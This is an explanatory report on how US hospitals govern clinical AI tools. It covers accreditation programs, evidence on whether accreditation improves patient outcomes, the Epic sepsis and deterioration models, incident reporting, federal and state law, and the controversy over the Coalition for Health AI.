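A reviewer could check whether a hospital has sound procedures, whether its staff follow them, or whether its patients do better as a result. Researchers who study health care quality call these, roughly, structure, process and outcome. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next. At the community hospital with the deterioration alert, nurses might reach every patient within the required ten minutes, but just as many patients might die because the alert comes too late for treatment to help.

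| What a review could measure | At the community hospital | Joint Commission | URAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | A written rule on testing and answering the alert | Yes | Yes |
| Practice | Test results on file; nurses who respond as the rule requires | Yes, for the tools the reviewer traces | Yes, through interviews and files |
| Patients' health | Fewer deaths or cardiac arrests on the wards | No known requirement | No known requirement |

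Test results are better evidence about patients than a policy is, but an accurate tool doesn't necessarily improve outcomes. An alert can correctly identify a deteriorating patient and still not help if no one responds. The Joint Commission looks at results in some other programs, such as the equity review that Hackensack University Medical Center passed in 2023, so it could presumably do the same for AI.

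### What research on hospital accreditation has found

The best-known US study is *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018), published in the medical journal BMJ. It compared 3,337 privately accredited hospitals, of which the Joint Commission had accredited 2,847, with 1,063 that state agencies inspected instead. The researchers used Medicare records of about 4.2 million admissions in 2014, for 15 common medical conditions and six types of surgery, and patients' ratings of their hospitals from a national survey.

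| | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Died within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patient experience, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The first row shows a slightly lower death rate at accredited hospitals, but the difference was not statistically significant by the study's standard. If the two groups had equal death rates, chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. Lam and colleagues were making four main comparisons, each with its own chance of a false positive, so they had decided beforehand to accept only results that chance would produce less than 1.25% of the time. The differences in medical readmissions and patient experience easily met that standard, though patient experience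 was better at the state-inspected hospitals. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better overall than those accredited by its competitors.

Every hospital in the study was inspected, so the results don't show that inspection is useless. If private and state inspections each prevented thousands of deaths, and about equally many, the table would look much the same. A comparison between review and no review would be more useful for AI governance, but the study didn't include one.

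The Joint Commission objected strongly. Porter reported in *Biased Against Accredited Hospitals?* that two of its leaders said the researchers had compared "radically different" groups of hospitals. They had a point, since 93% of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, compared with about a third of those the Joint Commission accredited. Lam and colleagues adjusted for size, location, teaching status and patients' other illnesses, but Medicare's billing records contain little about how sick patients were on arrival. Large hospitals tend to get sicker patients, which would make accredited hospitals look worse than they are.

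The two leaders also calculated that patients at Joint Commission hospitals had 12,000 fewer deaths and 24,000 fewer readmissions. These numbers are the gaps of 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points multiplied by 3 million medical admissions. The calculation attributes each entire gap to accreditation, and the difference in deaths did not meet the study's own threshold for statistical significance. Within the study's margin of error, the number of fewer deaths could be anywhere from about 3,000 to 24,000.

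A newer study, *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026), avoids the problem of tiny rural hospitals by including only hospitals with at least 250 beds. It compared 946 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with 97 accredited by DNV, a competitor that visits every year instead of every three. The groups differed significantly on one of 24 measures, the heart failure death rate, which was 11.1% at the Joint Commission's hospitals and 11.7% at DNV's. With 24 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result. A large hospital's choice of accreditor therefore seems to matter very little, at least for the outcomes Medicare measures.

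The most suggestive evidence that inspections make a difference is research cited by Lam and colleagues. It found that mortality fell among patients admitted during unannounced Joint Commission inspections and afterward returned to its earlier level. Staff apparently took more care while inspectors were present. This is encouraging about inspections, but it also suggests that holding a certificate may do little for patients between them. URAC sends applicants its agenda about a month ahead, so its AI review may not even show how an organization operates in an ordinary week.

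### Reviews of the evidence, and one randomized trial

*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues, 2021), one of several reviews of the international research, covers 76 studies from 22 countries. Among the better-quality studies, 18 of 26 found improvements in measures of how staff work, such as hand washing, and the other eight found no change. Accredited hospitals also tended to discharge patients sooner. Results on deaths and infections conflicted, and readmissions and patient satisfaction showed no clear link to accreditation. The lead author worked for Saudi Arabia's hospital accreditor and so had a reason to favor accreditation, which makes the mixed findings on patients' health somewhat more believable.

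Pellegrini (2019), who defends accreditation, cited 170 articles with a statistical analysis, of which 135 favored accreditation or certification and four went against it. This count gives a survey of one hospital the same weight as a study of 4,400 hospitals, and researchers may be less likely to publish studies that found no effect. Pellegrini argues more convincingly that a study should measure what the accreditation was designed to improve. A hospital's AI certificate, for example, would not be expected to lower its rate of infections after hip surgery.

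Hussein and colleagues' review and an earlier one, Brubakk, Vist and colleagues' *A systematic review of hospital accreditation* (2015), include only one randomized trial between them. Researchers randomly chose 10 of 20 South African public hospitals to begin an accreditation program, while the other 10 carried on as before. Compliance with the accreditor's standards rose substantially in the first group and stayed flat in the second. But of eight quality indicators, only nurses' opinion of care clearly improved. Completeness of medical records, patients' understanding of their medicines, and hospital sanitation barely changed.

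This is close to what a skeptic of governance reviews would predict, which is that hospitals get better at meeting the standards and little else changes. But the trial was weak. The largest hospital dropped out, and the researchers cut the follow-up short because the comparison hospitals wanted accreditation too. They also gave up on measuring wound infections and newborn deaths because the data were too hard to collect, so they could have missed an improvement in either.

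### Why the comparisons cannot settle cause

Hospitals choose whether to seek accreditation, and the ones that do may already be better. A made-up example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose there are 50 well-funded hospitals where 9% of patients die and 50 poor ones where 11% die, all of the same size. A certificate that changes nothing goes to 40 of the well-funded hospitals and 10 of the poor ones. The average death rate at certified hospitals is then

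(40 × 9% + 10 × 11%) ÷ 50 = 9.4%,

and at the others it is 10.6%. The certificate appears to save 12 lives per 1,000 patients without having saved any.

Researchers with good data on money can adjust for it, but not for things nobody records, such as whether the chief nurse takes complaints seriously. The bias can go in either direction. Lam and colleagues thought selection would make the accredited hospitals look better, while the Joint Commission thought sicker patients made them look worse. Both may be right, and researchers can't tell from billing records which effect is larger.

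Following the same hospitals over time removes some of these differences but introduces others. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*, a study of South Korean hospitals, found that after hospitals won accreditation, fewer of their heart attack and stroke patients died within 30 days. But treatment for both conditions may have improved over those years regardless of accreditation.

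*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (Gutiérrez, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) compared accredited public hospitals with similar unaccredited ones and found no general improvement. Deaths in health ministry hospitals rose by 1.28 per 1,000 discharges after accreditation according to one of the study's two methods, and the researchers could not explain why. Accreditation gave hospitals access to public insurance money, and some may have passed by borrowing equipment and staff from each other, according to earlier interviews cited in the paper. A hospital network could do something similar in an AI review by showing every reviewer the same well-documented tool.

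The cleanest way to learn whether AI certification works would be to draw lots. If 60 hospitals applied, the Joint Commission could review 30 of them this year and the rest next year, and researchers could compare the two groups in between. But deaths would be a poor thing to compare. Suppose certification led hospitals to fix enough faulty tools to save one patient in 2,000, lowering the death rate from 2.5% to 2.45%. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting that reliably takes about

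16 × 0.025 × 0.975 ÷ 0.0005² ≈ 1.6 million

admissions in each group, and more once researchers allow for the fact that patients at one hospital resemble each other. Researchers would do better to count things nearer to the software, such as how many tools have been through a local test, how many faulty ones the hospital fixed or switched off, and how long the faults had lasted.

### How many hospitals test their own tools

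Certification has less to improve if most hospitals already do this testing. Paige Nong and colleagues examined how many do in a 2025 *Health Affairs* study, using data from a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, MedTech Dive reported.

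The federal health information technology office, ONC, has since analyzed the 2024 survey, and its figures look much better at first.

| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Tested any of their models | Tested all or most | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after introduction | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Most of the apparent jump from Nong's figures probably comes from a difference in counting. ONC reports that in 2023, 63% of hospitals tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, which nearly matches what Nong and colleagues found. The fair comparison is therefore with the 71% and 57% in the table, which is still real progress for one year. However, only about half of hospitals answered the survey, and those that do nothing about AI may have been less likely to respond. The survey also covers only predictive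 models, not software that drafts visit notes.

While 82% of hospitals said they had tested their AI for accuracy, 15% didn't know, which leaves only about 3% that said they hadn't. The survey usually goes to the chief information officer or whoever knows most about the hospital's technology. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has checked the sepsis model, probably nobody is in charge of checking it. A reviewer who has an inventory of the hospital's AI and asks how each tool was tested should find this gap.

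Testing also depends on money. Hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had higher profit margins, belonged to a larger system, or built the models themselves instead of using those that came with their record system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Nong warned in a University of Minnesota research brief that hospitals with fewer resources buy products "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients. These hospitals are therefore the least likely to test locally, even though they need it most.

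### The Epic sepsis model

The standard example of what can happen without local testing is Epic's model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic is the largest US vendor of electronic health records, and hundreds of hospitals were using the model. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* how it performed across 38,455 hospital stays.

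At the alert level they studied, the model flagged 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Epic had reported that the model scored a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. In Michigan, it did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In 2022 Epic released a revised version with a different definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 numbers therefore apply to a model that Epic has replaced. How the fault came to light is still relevant, because hospitals had the records to run the same check, but it took a university team to show publicly how badly the model could perform.

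Whether a governance review would have caught the problem depends on what evidence the reviewer accepted. A hospital could have shown a contract, a committee's approval and the vendor's accuracy figures for a model that missed two patients in three. If the reviewer had required results from the hospital's own wards, someone would have had to check how the model performed there. Of the two programs, only URAC's is publicly known to require such results.

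### What a study of a single tool can show

A July 2026 study in *NEJM AI* by researchers at RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers went further and counted deaths. It examined another Epic model, the Epic Deterioration Index, which is a real counterpart of the community hospital's alert. The index calculates a new score for each patient every 15 minutes from 31 items in the record, including vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments, as Pennic (2026) explained in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*.

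When the score reaches the red zone, at about 60, the software messages the phones of the hospital's rapid response team, a group with critical care training that goes to patients on ordinary wards. To limit needless alerts, it sends no message if the patient is already getting intensive or comfort care, or has set off another rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

After the 11 hospitals introduced the system, the teams were involved in 37.5% of high-risk patients' hospital stays, up from 25.3%, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The death rate in this group fell from 23.1% to 18.6%.

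The 18% reduction that most reports gave is in the adjusted odds of death, and is easily misread as a reduction in the death rate. A death rate of 23.1% means odds of 0.231 ÷ 0.769, or about 0.30. Cutting those odds by 18% gives about 0.246, which is a death rate of 19.8%. The adjusted result is therefore a fall of roughly 3.3 percentage points, or one fewer death for every 30 high-risk patients. That would still be a very large benefit for software the hospitals already had.

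Pennic wrote that the study "proved" the alerts had driven the reduction, which is too strong a claim for a comparison of patients before and after a change. Becker's Hospital Review reported that RWJBarnabas was finishing its move to Epic's record system in 2024, so the alert was not the only change.

A subtler problem is that the study classes patients as high-risk by their score, which depends on what nurses record. Suppose 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients died before the change. After training, nurses take vital signs more often and catch 150 milder cases that briefly cross the high-risk threshold and would have gone unnoticed before. If six of these patients die, as they would have anyway, the death rate falls from 23.1% to 20.6% (237 of 1,150) even though nobody has lived longer. The researchers' adjustment for risk should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all of it.

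A randomized trial of a different warning system supports the general idea more firmly. The system looked for signs of worry in nurses' notes and records as the nurses entered them. The trial covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reported that 0.55% of patients died in the units with the system and 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death per 250 patients.

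At another hospital, researchers compared patients whose Epic scores fell just above and just below the alert level, who should otherwise be nearly alike. They found that the alerts led to fewer emergencies, such as transfers to intensive care (*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*). But an August 2026 survey of the field, *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, concluded that evidence of benefit to patients was limited and inconsistent, so a score that works well at one hospital may not at another.

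The successes and failures may differ largely in the work done around the software. Before RWJBarnabas spread the tool to its other hospitals, a committee at its flagship checked how often the alerts went off and whether they flagged the right patients, Becker's Hospital Review reported. The committee found the alerts oversensitive and adjusted them. It also decided to send them to the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or the patient's doctor. Stephen O'Mahony, one of the study's senior authors, credited the lower mortality to "the partnership around the algorithm".

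This study is a better argument for AI governance than anything the Joint Commission or URAC has published. Both organizations ask for local testing, clear responsibility and monitoring in their programs, and here those practices accompanied a large fall in deaths. RWJBarnabas also says it tracks deaths, intensive care admissions and falls to judge its AI, according to the American Hospital Association's *Patient Safety Member Story* (2025). But it did all this before the Joint Commission's certification existed, and it isn't known to hold the certificate now. The study therefore supports governing AI well, but doesn't show that an outside review makes a hospital do so.

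### What incident reports could add

Few AI tools will ever get a study of 23,000 patients. For the rest, reports from staff may be the only sign of harm. ECRI, the patient safety nonprofit, has run a reporting network for faulty medical devices since 1972 and opened it to AI errors in August 2026. Anyone working in health care can report a problem for free and in confidence. ECRI says its clinicians and engineers look into each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a danger, they warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

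ECRI points out that no central body in health care tracks how often AI tools are wrong or how often the errors reach patients. In its own survey of 124 people, mostly in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, and 9%, or about 11 people, knew of an error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% weren't sure whether they had seen a wrong output, even though their jobs involve knowing about such problems, so the real number of errors could be much higher. It could also be lower, since people who have seen a problem may be more likely to respond.

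Reports can reveal failures nobody thought to test for, but they can't show how often those failures happen. Suppose ECRI receives 30 reports about a note-drafting tool that doctors used for a million visits, and 10 about another that they used for 50,000. The first tool has 3 reports per 100,000 visits and the second has 20. Someone who saw only the report counts would think the safer tool was three times as bad as the other.

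Many errors also go unreported. According to TechTarget (2026), ECRI blames complicated reporting systems and workplaces where staff fear the consequences of speaking up. ECRI ranked poor recognition and reporting of harm fifth among its patient safety concerns for 2026, and problems with AI in diagnosis first. AI adds to the difficulty because its omissions, such as an allergy missing from a summary, are hard to notice.

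A governance review could make such reports more useful. A reviewer might ask to see every AI incident that staff reported in the past year and what the hospital did about each. A hospital with 100 AI tools and no reports would deserve more questions than a similar hospital with 15 reports. Treating a low count as a good grade would give managers a reason to discourage reporting.

### The arguments for and against governance reviews

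About one in six hospitals using predictive AI can't say whether anyone tested it for accuracy. The argument for reviews is that a hospital has to find its AI tools before it can check them, and applying for certification gives it a deadline for listing them. The list has practical uses, though opponents may call it paperwork. When the Michigan researchers published their findings on the sepsis model, a hospital with a good inventory could have looked up within minutes whether it used the model, at what alert level, and who had the authority to change it. An inventory would also help a hospital act on a future warning from ECRI, which is of little use if the hospital doesn't know it owns the product.

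A review also brings in someone with no stake in the tool. Nurses who silence the deterioration alert may not want to tell the executive who sponsored it, and the executive may not want to hear it, but the nurses might tell an outside reviewer. Some of the benefit may come before the reviewer arrives. Gutiérrez and colleagues cite research from the United Arab Emirates in which hospitals improved while they prepared for accreditation, then lost part of the gain but kept some of it for at least three years.

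One argument against these reviews is that they take staff time. Hussein and colleagues found that accreditation was consistently associated with more stress at work, and in one study nurses reported more anxiety and depression while preparing for it. At a small hospital, the person who writes the AI policy is probably the only one who could test the alert. If paperwork takes up the month that person would have spent comparing the alerts with what happened to patients, the hospital may end up less safe even though it earns its certificate.

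A reviewer can ask for test results in place of some of the documents. They would learn more from one page showing the number of alerts, how many were right and how many patients were missed than from a 40-page policy. Neither program is known to have replaced any documents with test results.

Selection bias is harder to rule out, because the hospitals that apply may already have safer AI than those that don't. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals, and the system hospitals were also more likely to test it. Large networks with spare staff are the most likely to apply first, and they probably have the least to gain. Hackensack Meridian says it had been governing its use of AI for four years when it applied. If most later applicants resemble it, certified hospitals will have safer AI than others, but mostly because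 of work they did before applying.

A certification that reliably identifies careful hospitals can help patients choose where to have a planned operation, even if it didn't make those hospitals careful. It doesn't help a patient at a rural hospital that uses an untested alert when there is no other hospital within 35 miles.

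## Private approval, government rules and the dispute over who should set standards

A hospital can use AI without a certificate, but it must obey the law. For some tools, the law requires more than the Joint Commission or URAC does, including evidence that the product works. For many others, such as most software that drafts notes and letters, it requires very little.

### What the law already covers

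The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. *AI Governance in Health Care*, a guide for hospital lawyers from the law firm Baker Donelson, describes a mix of older laws and newer rules, each written for its own purpose.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, and by March 2026 it had authorized more than 1,400 devices that use AI. Congress exempted software that supports a clinician's decisions if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings, must work with ordinary medical information, and must advise a health professional rather than a patient. The professional must also be able to review the reasons for the advice, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

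In January 2026 the FDA relaxed how it applies these tests. It will generally not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. It still treats software for urgent decisions as riskier, so the community hospital's deterioration alert probably counts as a device. Enforcement has been loose in practice, and hospitals used Epic's sepsis model for years without FDA authorization. Even an authorized alert could be right half the time at one hospital and one time in seven at another, so Baker Donelson tells hospitals to test locally regardless of what the FDA has decided.

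**Patient data and discrimination.** HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, protects the records that go into the alert but does not govern whether the alert is right. In early 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed stricter security rules under HIPAA and stressed in the accompanying explanation that organizations should consider AI in their routine risk assessments. HHS had not finalized the rules by mid-2026. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bars discrimination in federally funded health care, also applies to AI. Under a 2024 rule, hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision support tools use factors such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination.

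In 2024, the federal health information technology office adopted a rule, HTI-1, with the first federal requirement for AI transparency in certified health record software. Vendors must tell users about the predictive tools they supply, such as how they developed and tested them, but the rule sets no minimum accuracy. A later proposal, HTI-5, could limit the rule. If that happens, hospitals will depend more on what vendors choose to put on CHAI's model cards.

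Legislators in 45 states had introduced AI bills by early 2026. The laws that passed mostly concern disclosure and human review. Texas practitioners must tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, and must review every record it creates. From January 2027, Arizona will require documented consent for services involving AI. In 2025, Arizona, Illinois, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas prohibited insurers from using AI to refuse prior authorization without a physician's review.

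Colorado passed the broadest state law on AI, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. Most of the new law's obligations do not apply to organizations covered by HIPAA, which include nearly all hospitals. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but states have continued to pass them.

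### Tools that nobody has to prove accurate

HIPAA covers almost any tool that handles patients' records, so few hospital tools fall outside the law altogether, but many can be used without anyone having to show that they work.

| Tool | Does the FDA require evidence that it works? | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Software that reads CT scans | Yes | HIPAA, discrimination law |
| Deterioration alert | Probably, because staff must act quickly | The same, plus disclosure by the vendor if it comes with certified record software |
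| Model that predicts death within six months | Probably not, if doctors can see the reasons for its estimate | The same as for the alert |
| Software that drafts visit notes | Generally no | HIPAA, recording and consent laws, review of records in some states |
| Software that drafts a hospital's prior authorization requests | No | HIPAA |
| Forecasts of how many nurses a ward will need | No | Usually none specific to AI |

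The state laws on prior authorization restrict the insurer that decides on the request, so they do little to regulate the hospital's own software in the fifth row. If that software leaves out the test result that justifies a treatment, a human reviewer at the insurer may refuse the request in good faith.

A lawyer at the firm Honigman told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", with companies concentrating on uses that don't trigger device rules. A hospital's own governance matters most for these tools, because no regulator has reviewed them.

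### The case for private standards

Private bodies can move quickly, but they aren't always faster than government. The Joint Commission and CHAI launched a certification just under a year after announcing their partnership, while HHS's proposed security rules were still unfinished after more than a year. However, the federal disclosure rule for record software came out well before the Joint Commission's guidance.

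Private bodies can also recruit people who run AI in hospitals every day. A certifier can ask whether a hospital's AI committee meets and whether the night shift answers the AI's alerts. The FDA knows a great deal about testing products, but its reviewers don't normally examine these practices.

The third advantage usually claimed for private standards is that they can be changed quickly. A federal agency generally has to propose a rule, take comments and defend the result in court if someone sues, but URAC expected to revise its AI standards within months of its first accreditations. A private body could also weaken a standard without having to explain why, and patients have no formal way to challenge the change.

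A private standard can also be the same in every state. In *AHA Responds to OSTP Request on AI Policies for Health Care*, the American Hospital Association complained that differing state privacy laws had indirectly made it harder for hospitals to develop and use some AI tools. A network with hospitals in six states could train all its staff on one set of governance rules, but certification would not remove the problem because the network would still have to obey each state's laws.

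### Who pays, and who writes the standards

The Joint Commission and URAC both charge the organizations they review. Several bodies now approve AI governance, so a certifier that fails too many applicants may lose business to a less strict one. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created mortgage securities paid for the ratings.

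The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. In a 2013 study, Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely than those under the usual system to falsely report that a factory met the limits, and the factories they audited polluted less.

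Health care accreditors have a reason to be stricter than those auditors were. A scandal at one certified hospital could damage the reputation the Joint Commission has built over 75 years. Neither the Joint Commission nor URAC appears to publish how many applicants to its AI program fail or what reviewers most often find wrong. Publishing both could answer much of the criticism.

The people who write the standards may have interests of their own. URAC's expert committee included employees of companies that could apply for its approval, and CHAI's backers include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and Duke Health. A company can benefit from this influence even if everyone acts in good faith. Employees of a company that already produces 60 pages of documentation for each product may believe that every responsible company should, but the requirement would be much more expensive for a start-up with eight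 employees. Excluding industry would remove this bias, but it would also exclude many of the people who know how the tools fail.

Small hospitals might also be unable to afford the review. The Joint Commission's fees aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether a hospital with 25 beds could pay them. Staff time may cost more than the fee. CHAI tailored its playbooks to organizations of different sizes, which should help them prepare. But if buyers and courts come to expect a certificate, a small hospital that tests its tools well but can't afford the review could look careless.

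### The dispute over CHAI

In 2025 senior officials at HHS attacked the idea of CHAI as a standard setter. Besides writing guidance, CHAI had once planned a network of "assurance labs" to test AI products, but it eventually scrapped them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. The labs raised difficult questions about intellectual property, especially if academic medical centers housed them, because a start-up might have had to show its software to an institution building a rival product.

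Critics also said that representatives of Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic dominated CHAI's leadership, and that this would give big companies control over who could enter the market. One critic, the venture capital firm a16z, also had an interest in the outcome because it invests in start-ups.

In early October 2025, Politico reported that HHS had rejected CHAI's plan for private vetting of AI. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*, quoted Jim O'Neill, then the deputy secretary, as saying of the coalition, "They don't speak for us". He called it a potential "cartel" that could pressure start-ups to join in order to compete. Gizmodo reported that he also told Politico nobody should feel compelled to submit work for analysis by competitors.

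O'Neill and Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, repeated the criticism in the *Washington Examiner*, writing that HHS would not let CHAI or any other private group act as "an implicitly government-backed regulator". On October 8 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., praised their article on X and wrote, "We must not let the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) build a regulatory cartel", Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*. Moura (2025), in *Federal pushback on CHAI exposes rifts*, described the dispute as part of a wider disagreement among industry leaders, regulators and developers about who should set limits on AI in health care.

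CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, rejected the accusation, saying that its 3,000 members included start-ups and smaller health care providers, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups* (2025). Their membership shows that small organizations can join, but not how much influence they have, since a few large members could still write the coalition's documents. Drafts of the playbooks, with a record of whose objections changed them, would be better evidence.

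O'Neill later put his objection more mildly in Fierce Healthcare's *Deputy Secretary O’Neill talks radical transformation of government and AI*. He said private companies had a right to team up and say what they liked, but he didn't want anyone to think CHAI was the regulator or the only way to reach the government. Companies could talk to HHS directly, he said, without paying dues.

This milder objection is reasonable. The cartel charge fits the assurance labs better than the certification, because the Joint Commission reviews hospitals and doesn't test products. Vendors still face some pressure, because CHAI tells hospitals to ask them about training data and to put AI terms in contracts. But a start-up can answer those questions without joining CHAI, and a hospital that doesn't ask them takes a risk with its patients.

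The officials' position is also hard to reconcile with their department's other work. HHS already relies on private bodies for much of its hospital inspection, through deemed status, and its agency CMS checks their work. If HHS's concern is private power without public supervision, it could supervise AI certifiers the same way. So far it has put more effort into speeding up adoption. In a later request for comments, HHS asked how it could use its powers over regulation, payment and research to bring AI into care faster.

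### How a voluntary standard can become binding

The Joint Commission's AI standards are voluntary today, but they could become hard to avoid in several ways, most of which are still predictions.

The certification is still optional and separate from accreditation, but the Joint Commission could move some AI requirements into its ordinary hospital standards. Hospitals that failed to meet them would then risk losing the accreditation they use to qualify for Medicare, a risk few would take. The law firm Baker Donelson advises clients to prepare for an "evolving accreditation landscape".

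A malpractice insurer could charge less to hospitals certified for responsible use of AI, or refuse to cover those that aren't. Similarly, many insurers expect customers to use an extra login step before they will sell them a policy against cyberattacks. No malpractice insurer appears to have publicly required AI certification.

A hospital can bind a vendor to parts of CHAI's guidance by writing them into the contract, and the playbooks' sample clauses can help. A clause might require the alert's vendor to announce updates a month ahead, or let the hospital switch the product off without a penalty. Small hospitals have less power to insist on such terms. According to Baker Donelson, most vendor agreements make the health care organization responsible for consent, notification and compliance.

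If a patient is harmed, a court may ask whether the hospital took the care that a reasonable hospital would have taken. Baker Donelson calls the Joint Commission and CHAI's work "A New Standard of Care" in a heading, but predicts only that a certificate "may be relevant" in litigation and that organizations without a comparable framework may face more scrutiny.

Courts have used accreditation standards this way before. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, a 1965 Illinois case, a college football player lost part of his leg after a doctor put it in a cast that was too tight. The state's supreme court held that the jury could consider accreditation standards, state regulations and the hospital's bylaws as evidence of what the hospital should have done, though none of them was conclusive alone.

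A well-known test for negligence, from a 1947 opinion by the federal judge Learned Hand, shows why published guidance could matter in such a case. A party is negligent if the burden of a precaution (*B*) is smaller than the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Suppose testing the deterioration alert locally would cost $30,000 and would remove a 2% chance of harm worth $3 million. Then

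*P* × *L* = 0.02 × $3,000,000 = $60,000,

which is twice the cost of the test, so skipping it looks negligent. Juries rarely get figures this neat. But free templates lower the burden, and widely read guidance makes it harder for a hospital to argue that it didn't know about the risk.

The *Darling* decision creates a risk for hospitals that apply for certification, because a lawyer for an injured patient could use a hospital's own AI policy against it. A hospital that promised frequent checks and missed some could fare worse than one that promised few, as it could in a certification review. Baker Donelson recommends keeping test results, monitoring records and training logs as evidence of reasonable care, but these records help only if the hospital did what it promised.

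Most of the AI lawsuits that hospitals and clinics already face are based on older laws. In one, a patient sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego over AI software that recorded visits, allegedly without proper consent. Another case involves Heartland Dental in Illinois. Such cases can be expensive because some laws set damages for each violation. California's wiretap law allows $5,000 per violation, so 10,000 recorded visits could come to $50 million. Patients can bring such cases without relying on the Joint Commission's standards, though a hospital that had followed the guidance on consent would be less likely to face one.

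Congress could change who is liable when AI causes harm. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that senators from both parties introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers over defective designs and missing warnings. Under another draft, from March 2026, an organization that "substantially modifies" an AI system could be liable as a developer. That might discourage hospitals from training Epic's sepsis model on their own patients' data, a useful safety measure that Epic has advised, because doing so could make them liable as developers. Neither proposal was law by mid-2026.

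### Other approvals a buyer may meet

A hospital choosing between vendors may see several seals on their websites, and the seals can concern quite different things.

| Approval | What the reviewer examines |
|---|---|
| FDA authorization | One product, for a stated medical use |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organization manages AI, within limits it sets itself |
| HITRUST AI security certification | Whether an AI system is protected against attacks and data theft |
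| DirectTrust accreditation | An organization's AI policies and, at the higher level, how it puts them into practice |
| American College of Radiology accreditation, from 2027 | How an imaging facility governs, uses and monitors AI |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023 for organizations in any industry. It requires an organization to set an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, carry out internal audits, and correct any problems it finds. Certificates are issued by independent auditing companies, not by ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. They usually last three years, with a check each year.

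The applicant decides which parts of its business the audit covers, so the company that sells the deterioration alert could hold a genuine certificate that covers only its billing software. A buyer should ask for the certificate's statement of scope. The buyer should also ask for the alert's test results, because the auditor doesn't measure how often the alert is right.

Hospitals are receiving approvals too. In November 2026, Montefiore Nyack Hospital in New York reported that it was the first community hospital in the country to earn a national recognition for AI in medical imaging, according to Cedar News' *Montefiore Nyack Hospital Becomes First Community Hospital in Nation* (2026). The hospital has used AI in radiology since 2018, and its tools now flag urgent findings, speed up communication between stroke teams, analyze brain scans and support breast cancer screening.

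The article doesn't identify the body that granted the recognition. It may have been the American College of Radiology, which since 2024 has recognized imaging sites that have an AI governance group, keep an inventory of their algorithms and monitor the algorithms' performance. If so, the recognition is different from the full accreditation the college plans to pilot in 2027. It would also cover only radiology, so patients on the hospital's wards couldn't use it to judge an AI tool that alerts staff when a patient's condition is getting worse.

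### Who should answer for generative AI

The FDA is considering how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper and asked for comments by October 19. The paper covers tests before a device reaches patients, monitoring afterward in proportion to risk, and systems that can carry out tasks by themselves (FDA, 2026).

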